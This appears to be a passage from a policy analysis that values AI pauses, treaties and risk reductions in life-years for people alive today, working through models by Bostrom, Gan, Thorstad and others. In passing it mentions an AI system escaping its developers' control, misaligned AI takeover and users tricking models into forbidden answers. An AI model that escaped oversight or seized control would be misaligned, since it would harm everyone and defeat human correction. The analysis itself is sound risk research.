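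Another option is to report the average gain in life expectancy. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, propose it as the common basis for the different money values that governments put on longer life. The average gain is 9.6 years per person for the ten-year treaty and 45 for prevention. In most policy comparisons, an average hides how many people benefit, but that isn't a problem here because extinction threatens everyone. The average does hide how much more the young would still have to lose than the old after a delay.

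## Permanent, temporary and displaced reductions in risk

The ten-year treaty delayed an extinction that was otherwise certain. Supporters of real proposals claim instead that a measure would reduce the risk by some number of percentage points. How much each point benefits people alive today depends on what happens to the risk afterwards.

A measure that cuts this year's chance of extinction from 1% to zero can add very different amounts to the average person's life, depending on what happens to the risk afterwards. The figures here assume the constant 2.5% annual mortality of Bostrom's simplest model. If the chance would also have been 1% in every later year, and the measure removes it from all of them, the average person gains 11.4 years. If the measure lapses after a year and the risk returns to 1%, the gain is 103 days. If the 1% was the risk of a single dangerous step, such as switching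 on a much more powerful AI, and the measure only delays that step by ten years, the gain is 32 days.

A displaced risk is one that moves unchanged from an earlier date to a later one. Only a one-off risk can be displaced, because it comes from an event rather than from the passing of time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a one-off risk a step risk, and that the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a transition risk. A one-off risk p adds −ln(1 − p) to the accumulated hazard H on the day of the event. For p = 1% this is about 0.01, the same as a year at a hazard of 1%, so a forecast for a single year would be about the same for both.

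### Life expectancy under a constant hazard

If ordinary mortality m and the catastrophe hazard h are both constant, the chance of being alive after t years is e^(−(m+h)t), and remaining life expectancy, the area under this curve, is

1/(m + h).

With m = 2.5% and h = 1% a year, this is 1/0.035, or 28.6 years. Without the hazard it would be 40 years, so removing the hazard for good adds

1/m − 1/(m + h) = 11.4 years.

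Now suppose a measure removes the hazard for D years, after which it returns. During those years people die only of ordinary causes, and they live (1 − e^(−mD))/m years on average. A share e^(−mD) of them reach the end of the period, and each of these can then expect another 1/(m + h) years. Adding the two parts and subtracting the original 1/(m + h) gives the gain:

(1 − e^(−mD)) × [1/m − 1/(m + h)].

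The expression in square brackets is the gain from permanent removal, so a temporary removal gives a share 1 − e^(−mD) of it. For a ten-year removal the share is 22%, or 2.5 of the 11.4 years. The share does not depend on h, so it is the same whether the hazard is 0.1% a year or 10%.

The postponement formula gave the same share for an extinction that was certain to happen. The shares match because removing a constant hazard for ten years delays extinction by ten years, whenever it would have come. An extinction due in year 3 comes in year 13, and one due in year 60 comes in year 70. Under constant mortality, every such postponement is worth 22% of prevention, so their average is too. As with deaths averted, counting only up to a fixed date can hide the fact that the measure merely postpones extinction. The chance of extinction within fifty years falls from 39% to 33%, but only because extinctions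 that would have come in years 40 to 50 now come after year 50.

The match is exact only if people do not age. With the life tables, permanently removing a 1% hazard gives the average person about 10.5 more years of life, and removing it for ten years gives 3.1, or about 30% as much. The share was 21% when extinction was otherwise certain and immediate. It is higher here because many of the possible extinction dates are decades away.

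The formula also assumes that the measure removes the hazard completely. If the measure only lowers the hazard to h′ for D years, the share becomes 1 − e^(−(m+h′)D). Halving a 1% hazard permanently would add 4.8 years, while halving it for ten years would add 1.2 years, or 26% as much.

A reduction in risk given in percentage points also means little unless the period is stated. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that even a small cut in the risk over a billion years would require an enormous cut in the risk per century. The problem is smaller for people alive today, but it remains. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of extinction within fifty years is 39%. A government could lower that chance by one percentage point either by removing the risk for the next twenty months or by permanently lowering it to about 0.97% a year.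 The temporary removal would add 167 days to the average person's life expectancy and the permanent reduction would add 98, because the temporary one takes full effect while nearly everyone alive today is still living.

### What a spared life is worth

Analysts often multiply a reduction in risk by the number of people exposed to it. With eight billion people, cutting this year's risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. The number of life-years gained depends on what happens to the risk afterwards. If the whole danger lay in this year and is now gone for good, each person saved lives another 40 years on average, for a total of 3.2 billion life-years. If the hazard continues in later years, each lives another 1/(m + h) years on average, where m is the annual death rate from other causes and h is the annual hazard of catastrophe. At a hazard of 1%, the total is 2.3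 billion. If the measure only delayed the danger by D years, each gains about D years, or 8.8 when D is ten, for a total of 0.7 billion.

If the hazard continues, crediting every spared person with an ordinary lifespan overstates the benefit. Multiplying the result by m/(m + h), where m is the ordinary death rate and h is the hazard rate, corrects for this. The correction is small when the hazard is low and grows as the hazard rises.

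| Hazard that continues | Average years left to a spared person | Correction m/(m + h) | Correction with the life tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% a decade | 37.2 | 93% | 95% |
| 1% a year | 28.6 | 71% | 77% |
| 5% a year | 13.3 | 33% | 36% |

The correction is a little smaller with the life tables because constant mortality gives some people extremely long lives, and a continuing hazard shortens these the most.

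The rate of 1.85% a decade is Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. They estimate that preventing a global catastrophe about a decade from now would save 14.6 billion American life-years, using ordinary life expectancy and ignoring the chance that a later catastrophe cuts those lives short. At their rate, this makes the total about 7% too high if a catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills five of every nine people, as they assume, each person's risk is about 1.03% a decade and the corrected total is 96% of the original. Either way, the error is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the risk estimates.

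The correction is large for someone who thinks the danger is much greater. If the risk of extinction is 5% a year, a person who escapes it this year can expect only about 13 more years of life. At nearly 9% a year, they can expect 8.8, so removing this year's risk for someone is worth no more than displacing a one-off catastrophe by ten years.

With a higher hazard, a measure therefore spares more lives, but each spared life is worth less. Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that for humanity as a whole the two effects can cancel exactly. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk.

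For people alive today the cancellation is only partial, because they face ordinary mortality regardless of the hazard. Removing the hazard for one year gives them about h/(m + h) years each, which can never exceed one year. For the three hazards in the table, the gain is 0.07, 0.29 and 0.67 years. Raising the hazard from 1% to 5% a year multiplies the lives spared by five but the life-years gained by only about 2.3.

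Some estimates assume that the danger does not return. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) treats extinction by AI as a single risk that could strike only at the end of a ten-year period. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have 30 left by then, and the paper reduces the value of the spared life accordingly. If a further extinction risk of 1% a year followed, that person could expect to live about 26 of those 30 years, or about 15.5 if the risk were 5% a year. Jones notes that other extinction risks could enter the model through its discount factor.

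### How long a reduction lasts

A measure's persistence is how long it lowers the risk. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán gives the example of a law restricting computing power for AI that a new government overturns five years later. A shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids might work for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán suspects that persistence rarely exceeds fifty years, because political and technological changes make old measures less effective and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually. This is a hypothesis without data to support it. If another government would have passed the same law five years later, the first government's law changes the hazard only during those five years.

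How long a reduction in risk lasts matters far more for humanity as a whole than for people alive today. In the simplest case that Muñoz Morán models, the extinction risk is about 0.22% a year, or 20% a century, and every year of human survival counts equally, however distant. A small reduction in risk that lasts fifty years is then worth about 11% as much as one that lasts 2,000 years, and one that lasts five years is worth about 1% as much. If we keep the same extinction risk but count only people alive today, who also face an ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year, the shares rise to 74% and 13%. Most of these people would die of other causes before they could benefit from a longer reduction, so they lose much less when it ends.

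Thorstad reaches a similar result for humanity when he re-examines a proposed biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If the total extinction risk is 20% a century, the programme costs five times as much per life-year if it lowers the risk only in this century rather than in every century. If the total risk is 1% a century, it costs a hundred times as much. He argues that the single-century calculation is more realistic, because people today have little control over the risks of distant centuries. This objection makes little difference when we count only people alive today, since a measure that works for a century outlasts nearly all of them. Whether it works for five years or fifty matters much more to them.

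Few measures work at full strength until a fixed date and then stop. An inspectorate may lose its budget bit by bit, or companies may gradually learn how to get round a rule. Suppose a measure lowers the hazard by a small amount ε and the reduction then fades at a rate f, so that ε × e^(−ft) remains after t years. By then a share e^(−(m+h)t) of today's people are still alive. The measure is sparing them at a rate of ε × e^(−ft) a year, and each spared person can expect another 1/(m + h) years. Adding this up over all future years gives a total gain per person of

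ε / [(m + h)(m + h + f)].

With no fading, f is zero and the gain is ε/(m + h)². A fading reduction therefore keeps a share

(m + h) / (m + h + f)

of the permanent value. In the example with m = 2.5% and h = 1%, a reduction that fades at 10% a year keeps 0.035/0.135, or 26%. Lowering the hazard from 1% to 0.9% would give the average person about 298 days if the reduction were permanent, but only 77 days if it faded at this rate, which halves it every seven years. At 2% a year it would keep 64%. These rates are only illustrations. The formula also requires the reduction to be small, because a large one would noticeably change how many people are alive later and how long they can expect to live.

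### A danger that lasts ten years

All these calculations assume that the hazard would otherwise stay the same indefinitely, but many people who fear extinction think humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will drop to a low level if humanity survives long enough to learn to manage its new technologies. *High risk, low reward* traces this idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Shulman and Thornley question their constant rate for a different reason. They say the most dangerous time for AI may be more than a decade away, though they expect better preparation to partly offset this.

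Thorstad shows why the length of the danger matters by imagining a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, someone who survives Saturday has an 80% chance of a long life. If it lasts a year, that person can expect to live about four more days.

For a milder case, take the hazard of 1% a year again, but let it last for ten years and then fall to zero. Remaining life expectancy is now the average time that people live during the ten years, plus 40 years for each person who gets through them:

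(1 − e^(−0.35))/0.035 + e^(−0.35) × 40 = 8.4 + 28.2 = 36.6 years.

Ten years of danger shorten the average person's life by 3.4 years, compared with 11.4 if the danger never ended. Someone saved at the start of the ten years can expect to live another 36.6 years, which is 92% of the ordinary remaining lifespan, compared with 71% if the danger is permanent. If the hazard is 5% a year, the shares are 65% for ten years of danger and 33% for permanent danger. The correction for later danger is therefore much smaller when the dangerous period is short.

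It can also make a temporary measure as good as a permanent one, but only if the danger passes by a certain date whatever anyone does. A measure that removes the hazard for ten years then covers the whole dangerous period, and people gain all 3.4 years. If the danger instead comes with a stage of technology, and the measure only delays humanity from reaching that stage, the ten dangerous years begin when the measure ends, and people gain only 22% of the 3.4 years. The table gives the average gain in years per person.

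| Measure | 1% a year without end | 1% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the hazard for good | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Removes the hazard for the next ten years | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Removes the hazard for the next five years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Moves the whole danger ten years later | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Which row fits a real pause depends on what people do during it.

A reduction in risk that fades loses less of its value when the danger is short. If the danger lasts ten years, a small reduction that fades at 10% a year is worth 65% as much as a permanent one, instead of 26%, because the years in which it would be weakest are no longer dangerous. But a measure taken now that lapses after five years gains nothing if the ten dangerous years start a decade from now.

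For humanity as a whole, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how safe the later period is. *High risk, low reward* considers a case in which the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. This is worth 160 centuries of human life if the later risk is 0.01% a century, but only 1.6 if it is 1%. A reply to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post on the same argument, objects that it is a strong assumption that the risk stays even as high as 0.01% in every later century, because richer societies would probably spend more and more on avoiding death. This dispute makes almost no difference for people alive today. If the later risk were 1% a century, a person spared from the present danger would still have 99.6% of an ordinary lifespan ahead. It also matters little to them whether the dangerous period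 lasts two centuries or never ends.

A remote chance of lasting safety cannot dominate the calculation for people alive today. In a forum reply, Thorstad grants that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives astronomical value to reducing extinction risk, since the safe future could be so long. But a person alive today can gain only about 40 years from that future. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger will vanish after this year and a 70% chance that it will stay at 1% a year, a spared life is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 28.6, or 32 years. If the chance that the danger will vanish is one in a million, a spared life is worth 28.6 years, the same to one decimal place as if there were no such chance.

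## When a pause lowers the risk as well as moving it

A pause that doesn't lower the risk gives people alive today only the years of the delay. Supporters of pauses expect more, because researchers could use the time to make the dangerous step safer. The value of such a pause comes from both the delay and the lower risk.

Suppose the step to much more powerful AI comes T years from now and kills everyone with probability p. On average, each person alive today then expects to lose p times the area under the survival curve after T. If a pause moves the step to T + D and changes its risk to p′, the expected loss becomes p′ times the area after T + D. The pause therefore gives each person

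p × ∫ S(t) dt from T to T + D, plus (p − p′) × ∫ S(t) dt from T + D onward.

The p term is the value of postponement, and the (p − p′) term is the value of prevention.

In this example, a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening ten years from now, and a five-year pause would delay that risk and lower it to 15%. With constant mortality of 2.5% a year and no catastrophe, the average person alive today would live 3.66 years between year 10 and year 15, and 27.5 years after that. Delaying the risk therefore adds 0.2 × 3.66 = 0.73 years per person, and lowering it adds 0.05 × 27.5 = 1.37 years. The total gain is 2.1 years per person, or about 17 billion life-years for eight billion people. The life tables give slightly more, about 2.4 years each.

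Removing the whole risk in year 10 would have given each person 6.2 years, so the pause is worth about a third as much. Under constant mortality this share is

1 − (p′/p) × e^(−mD),

whatever the date T. When p′ equals p, it reduces to the share for a pure postponement. The LessWrong post that guessed at a fall from 10% to 5% over a ten-year pause was therefore describing something worth 61% as much as removing the risk. If the commenter was right that the risk would not fall, the pause is worth 22%.

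Postponement and prevention contribute equally when the pause cuts the risk by a fraction e^(mD) − 1 of itself. That is 13% for a five-year pause and only 2.5% for a one-year pause. If a one-year pause lowers a 20% risk to anything below 19.5%, most of its value comes from prevention. The same fraction marks the point where a pause starts to do harm. If a one-year pause raises a 20% risk above 20.5%, people alive today lose more years than the delay gives them. For short pauses, the delay itself hardly matters, and nearly everything depends on whether the risk goes up or down. (All this leaves out the longer lives that safe AI might bring, which would make waiting more costly.)

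### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Whether a pause lowers the risk depends partly on where the danger comes from. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state hazards, which come from being in some condition, from step hazards, which come from moving to a new one. A state hazard builds up with time. The longer a company runs an AI system that might escape its control, the more chances the system has to do so. A step hazard, such as the danger of training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, is in the simplest case the same whether the step takes a month or a year.

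If developers move through a series of models, the accumulated hazard is the sum, over all the models, of

u × t + k,

where u is a model's monthly state hazard, t is the number of months that developers spend at that stage, and k is the hazard of the step to the next one. Slowing down raises every t and leaves every k alone. Suppose there are four stages of six months each, with a state hazard of 0.1% a month and a step hazard of 3%. The total is 0.024 + 0.12 = 0.144, a 13.4% chance of catastrophe. At half the speed it is 0.048 + 0.12 = 0.168, or 15.5%. The slowdown moves the average danger back by a little over a year, which would make up for a rise of about 3% in the risk, but the risk has risen by 15%. If researchers used the extra time to halve both hazards at every stage, the chance would instead fall to 8%.

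Waiting helps only if safety improves faster than danger builds up. Bostrom traces a minimal version of this rule to Damon Binder, who in 2021 weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a background danger that continues until the launch. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, at the same rate as the background danger accumulates. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background danger of extinction is 0.2% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk reaches about 2%. Starting from 20%, that takes more than twenty years. People alive today who expect a normal lifespan after the launch should wait slightly longer, until the risk is about 1.6%, because each year of waiting also postpones the remaining risk.

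Some economists have used state hazard to argue against slowing technology down at all. In a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume that the yearly hazard depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers the total risk if a safe level lies ahead. If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed. It is also certain if technology stops for good at a level that carries any hazard. They add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise for a while and then fall, and growth makes the fall come sooner. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high."

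In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, Web Smith concludes from this work that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe." That is true of a permanent freeze, but a catastrophe that is only eventual matters little to people alive today. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, extinction takes a thousand years on average, and the hazard shortens their lives by an average of about 1.5 years. A 20% risk of extinction tomorrow would shorten them by eight. When a step to new technology would permanently end a yearly hazard h, they gain from taking it now only if its risk is below h/(m + h), where m is their yearly risk of dying from other causes. For a hazard of 0.1%, that limit is 3.8%. Someone who counts all future generations might accept a much higher risk to escape certain extinction.

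Trammell and Aschenbrenner are also much less sure about step hazard. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the 2025 version, they say that running dangerous experiments sooner leaves cumulative risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. In that case, faster growth increases it. Even if cumulative risk stays the same, bringing it forward is a loss for people alive today, because it takes away the years in between.

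In the 2024 draft, the hazard at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Halving the speed therefore multiplies the total step hazard by 2^(1−ζ). With ζ = 1, the total stays the same. With ζ = 1.5, it falls by 29% even if nobody learns anything during the slowdown, and with ζ = 0.5, it rises by 41%. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns an acceleration of technology across the board. They say that encouraging protective technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may lower risk by more than changing the overall speed would. A pause in frontier AI that lets medicine and computer security continue is closer to this selective policy than to general stagnation.

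### A model of a company that pauses

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026), models a leading AI company that faces both state and step hazards. The company divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazards of both kinds by the same proportion.

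The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would be about 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan writes that the resulting numbers "are not estimates." He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

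Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan worked backwards. He treated the 40% scenario as a twelve-month pause at the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research and no growth in computing power during the pause. He then solved for the research productivity that would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. So he assumed, rather than found, that a year's pause roughly halves the risk, and the interesting results concern timing and what happens if that assumption is wrong.

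The table varies the assumption, using Gan's formula for the pause and keeping the full-speed risk at 75%. The last column gives the gain to the average person alive today, with constant mortality and a one-year delay. It assumes that loss of control would kill everyone and that all the danger falls at the end of the period, whereas in the model three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

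| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after the pause | Years gained per person |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 40% | 13.9 |
| Half of that | 57% | 7.4 |
| A quarter | 67% | 3.9 |
| None | 76% | 0.5 |

Postponement contributes 0.7 years in every row. The total gain in the last row is less than 0.7 years because running the existing model for a year adds a small risk.

Gan also calculates the value of one more month of waiting at different stages. Let g be the rate at which a month's safety research lowers later hazard, A the hazard still to come, and w the state hazard of standing still for a month. A month's pause reduces accumulated hazard by about gA − w. At the start, g is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces hazard by 0.117, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later, less hazard remains for new knowledge to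 reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. The value of a month's pause falls to zero at month 15.9 and is negative after that. By the end of the eighteen months, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, and a month of waiting at that level would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

This result counts strongly against a last-minute pause, but all the rules that Gan compares leave the strongest model in use. A company that locked away its newest model while studying it might avoid much of the state hazard. For many settings of his own model, Bostrom similarly recommends moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

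The best time to pause also depends on how safety research changes as models get stronger. In Gan's basic scenario, a twelve-month pause that moves capability researchers' computing power into safety work is best at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tries a case where research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value along the way. The best starting date is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Tripled productivity alone does not move the best date, and the loss of knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.1. On these numbers, a company that is unsure when to pause adds little risk by pausing early.

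A more ambitious plan lowers the risk further. For a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the development research that used to take half of the company's supply takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research until the end. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if safety research is as productive as the fitted value implies, and 8% if it is 0.69 times as productive. Customers get no service for thirty months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

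If the catastrophe meant extinction, lowering its risk from 75% to 8% would give the average person almost 26 more years of life, less than nine months of which would come from the delay.

Gan mainly asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In his scenario, the last model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling without any safety knowledge, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. The government would therefore need evidence about productivity first, and Gan concludes that gathering it would make such a promise feasible. Even if the ceiling is kept, the total risk could be high. The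 scenario's ceiling of 4.9% a month still permits a 77% chance of catastrophe over thirty months, although the company in the ambitious plan stays far below that.

### How a pause can add to the risk

In Gan's model, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe when safety research achieves nothing. One rule, based on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, reserves large shares of computing power for customers and for safety. This leaves only 7.7% for capability research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. In that case, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal would make the company do its research with out-of-date models. With a lag of 21 months, this raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes near the end, when the current model is most dangerous.

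Gan then compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and about danger after the period ends. Reserving computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. A pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of requiring out-of-date models ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. The rules that reliably help are those that put more computing power into safety early on.

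Another worry is overhang, the idea that computing power keeps accumulating during a pause and lets developers advance faster when it ends, which shortens the delay. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual research share finishes only 5.2 months late, because it has more computing power when it resumes. Postponement alone would therefore give people alive today at most about five more months of life.

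Overhang can lower the risk as well as raise it, because a company that catches up quickly spends less time with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario where safety research is useless, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that chance. These results assume that step hazard doesn't depend on speed. If rushed steps are more dangerous, as with an exponent ζ of 1.5, catching up at twice the pace would raise the step hazard by 41% and could easily cancel the reduction. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and his paper's abstract warns that badly implemented pauses "could do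 more harm than good."

A pause can also be less effective if one developer stops and others carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

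Leakage replaces the paused developer's risk with somebody else's. Suppose a careful leader would take the step now with a 10% risk of killing everyone. It pauses for six months instead, and a reckless rival then takes the step with a 15% risk. The average person gains 18 days from the delay but loses almost two years from the extra risk. If the rival were the more careful of the two, the same pause would do a lot of good. The case for pausing alone therefore depends as much on who is second in the race as on what the leader does with the time.

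In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when such a lone pause would happen. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. When the leader fears a catastrophe and is far enough ahead, it pauses. The state behind may then race, seeing the pause as its only chance to overtake. They call this outcome Subversion.

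The main conclusion is more hopeful. If each state thinks that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with what it could gain by winning, pausing is in its own interest and a mutual pause can hold. At intermediate levels of concern, both would prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and so does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

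This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly, the model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe. It helps explain when states would agree to stop, but it cannot show that stopping would lower p′.

### How long the proposed delays would last

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent both leakage and a race to catch up. The United States and China would lead a coalition intended to include nearly every country. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone whose AI chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research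 that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would otherwise make training runs of the same size more dangerous every year. The halt would last until researchers had dealt with the risks, "potentially decades."

The expectation that the risk would fall during the halt depends on the problem being hard. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal by adjusting its internal parameters, and that developers cannot even stop users from tricking current models into forbidden answers. If so, a few months of extra work won't be enough, and a short pause would mostly postpone the danger. A critic could accept this and still doubt that the halt would help. The treaty's limit on training is below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's models have made safety research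 far more productive than it was a few years ago. Under the treaty, researchers could keep using existing models but could not train and study stronger ones. If safety research needs stronger models, much of the extra time would be wasted. Inspectors might also find it hard to tell safety research from the research that the treaty bans.

Amodei wants a shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that slowing capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two, as Gan reports. The AI Futures Project's figure of about a year before a rival catches up suggests a similar length.

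The table shows what delays of these lengths are worth to people alive today if the delays only postpone an extinction that would otherwise happen now. It uses the life tables, with 8.3 billion people. The last column shows how many percentage points a 20% risk would have to fall at the end of the delay for prevention to be worth as much as the postponement.

| Delay | Life-years gained if extinction is certain (billions) | Share of prevention's value | Equivalent cut in a 20% risk |
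|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, such as a short halt in training | 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.02 points |
| Six months, if the United States pauses alone | 4.1 | 1.1% | 0.2 points |
| One year, the low end of Amodei's range | 8.3 | 2.2% | 0.5 points |
| Two years, the high end, or a US–China deal without global enforcement | 16.5 | 4.4% | 0.9 points |
| Twenty years, under a global treaty | 152 | 41% | 14 points |

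The two-week row is optimistic. A company that stops training for two weeks while its competitors continue may not delay a catastrophe at all, and even if it does, each person gains at most two weeks of life. A pause like this is worthwhile mainly if the company uses it to fix something.

If extinction is less than certain, the life-years in the table shrink in proportion to its probability. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's view that there is a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." If that meant extinction, delaying it by a year would give the average person between 36 and 91 days of expected life. If researchers used the year to reduce a 25% risk to 22.5%, they would add another 1.1 years. People alive today would therefore gain little from a year or two of slower progress that only postponed the risk, but a good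 deal if it also reduced the risk even modestly.

A treaty that held for decades would help people alive today a great deal, even if researchers learned nothing in that time. After a twenty-year halt, an unchanged 20% risk would do them about as much harm as a 12% risk would have done at the start. After forty years, it would do as much harm as a risk of 5 or 6%. But if the treaty collapsed after two years and left the risk unchanged, they would gain only about a tenth as many years of life as from the twenty-year halt. If it collapsed into a race that raised the risk from 20% to 21%, they would gain nothing.

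## Deaths during the wait, if safe AI would lengthen lives

A five-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% would give the average person alive today about two more years of life, assuming that people who survive the arrival of powerful AI live ordinary lifespans. If safe AI would instead let them live for 1,400 years, then by the same calculation the pause would shorten the average person's life by about 51 years, because some people would die during the five years and miss the longer life.

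Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but only if the disease leaves enough time.

### Forty years against 1,400

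Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. He assumes that if it succeeds, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. He considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

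Let x be the probability of failure. Launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

At that limit, a launch gives the average person a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying at once. Their expected remaining life is 42 years, two more than without the launch.

In general, the threshold is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%.

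These thresholds only show when launching now is better than never launching. Launching later, after more safety research, could be better than either.

### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of a failed launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Someone alive today can then expect to live

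E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Suppose the risk is now 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With each year of delay, people lose an average of 28 years of expected life, because 2.5% of them die and lose an 80% chance of 1,400 years (0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400). They also gain one more year of ordinary life, plus 29.5 years from the safer launch (0.105 × 0.2 × 1,400). The total gain is 30.5 years, so waiting is just worth it. If the risk is now 10%, the loss is 31.5 years and the gain is less than 16, so launching immediately is better.

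The gain and the cost balance when the risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% in this example. The best launch date is the moment when the risk falls to that level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the starting risk is 20%, the formula gives a wait of 0.7 years, and if it is 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. Below 18.6%, the formula gives a negative date, which means launching at once. With a 50% starting risk, waiting raises the average person's expected lifespan from 700 years to about 910, even though in the model a fifth of today's people die before the launch.

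The table, from Bostrom's results, shows the best wait for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
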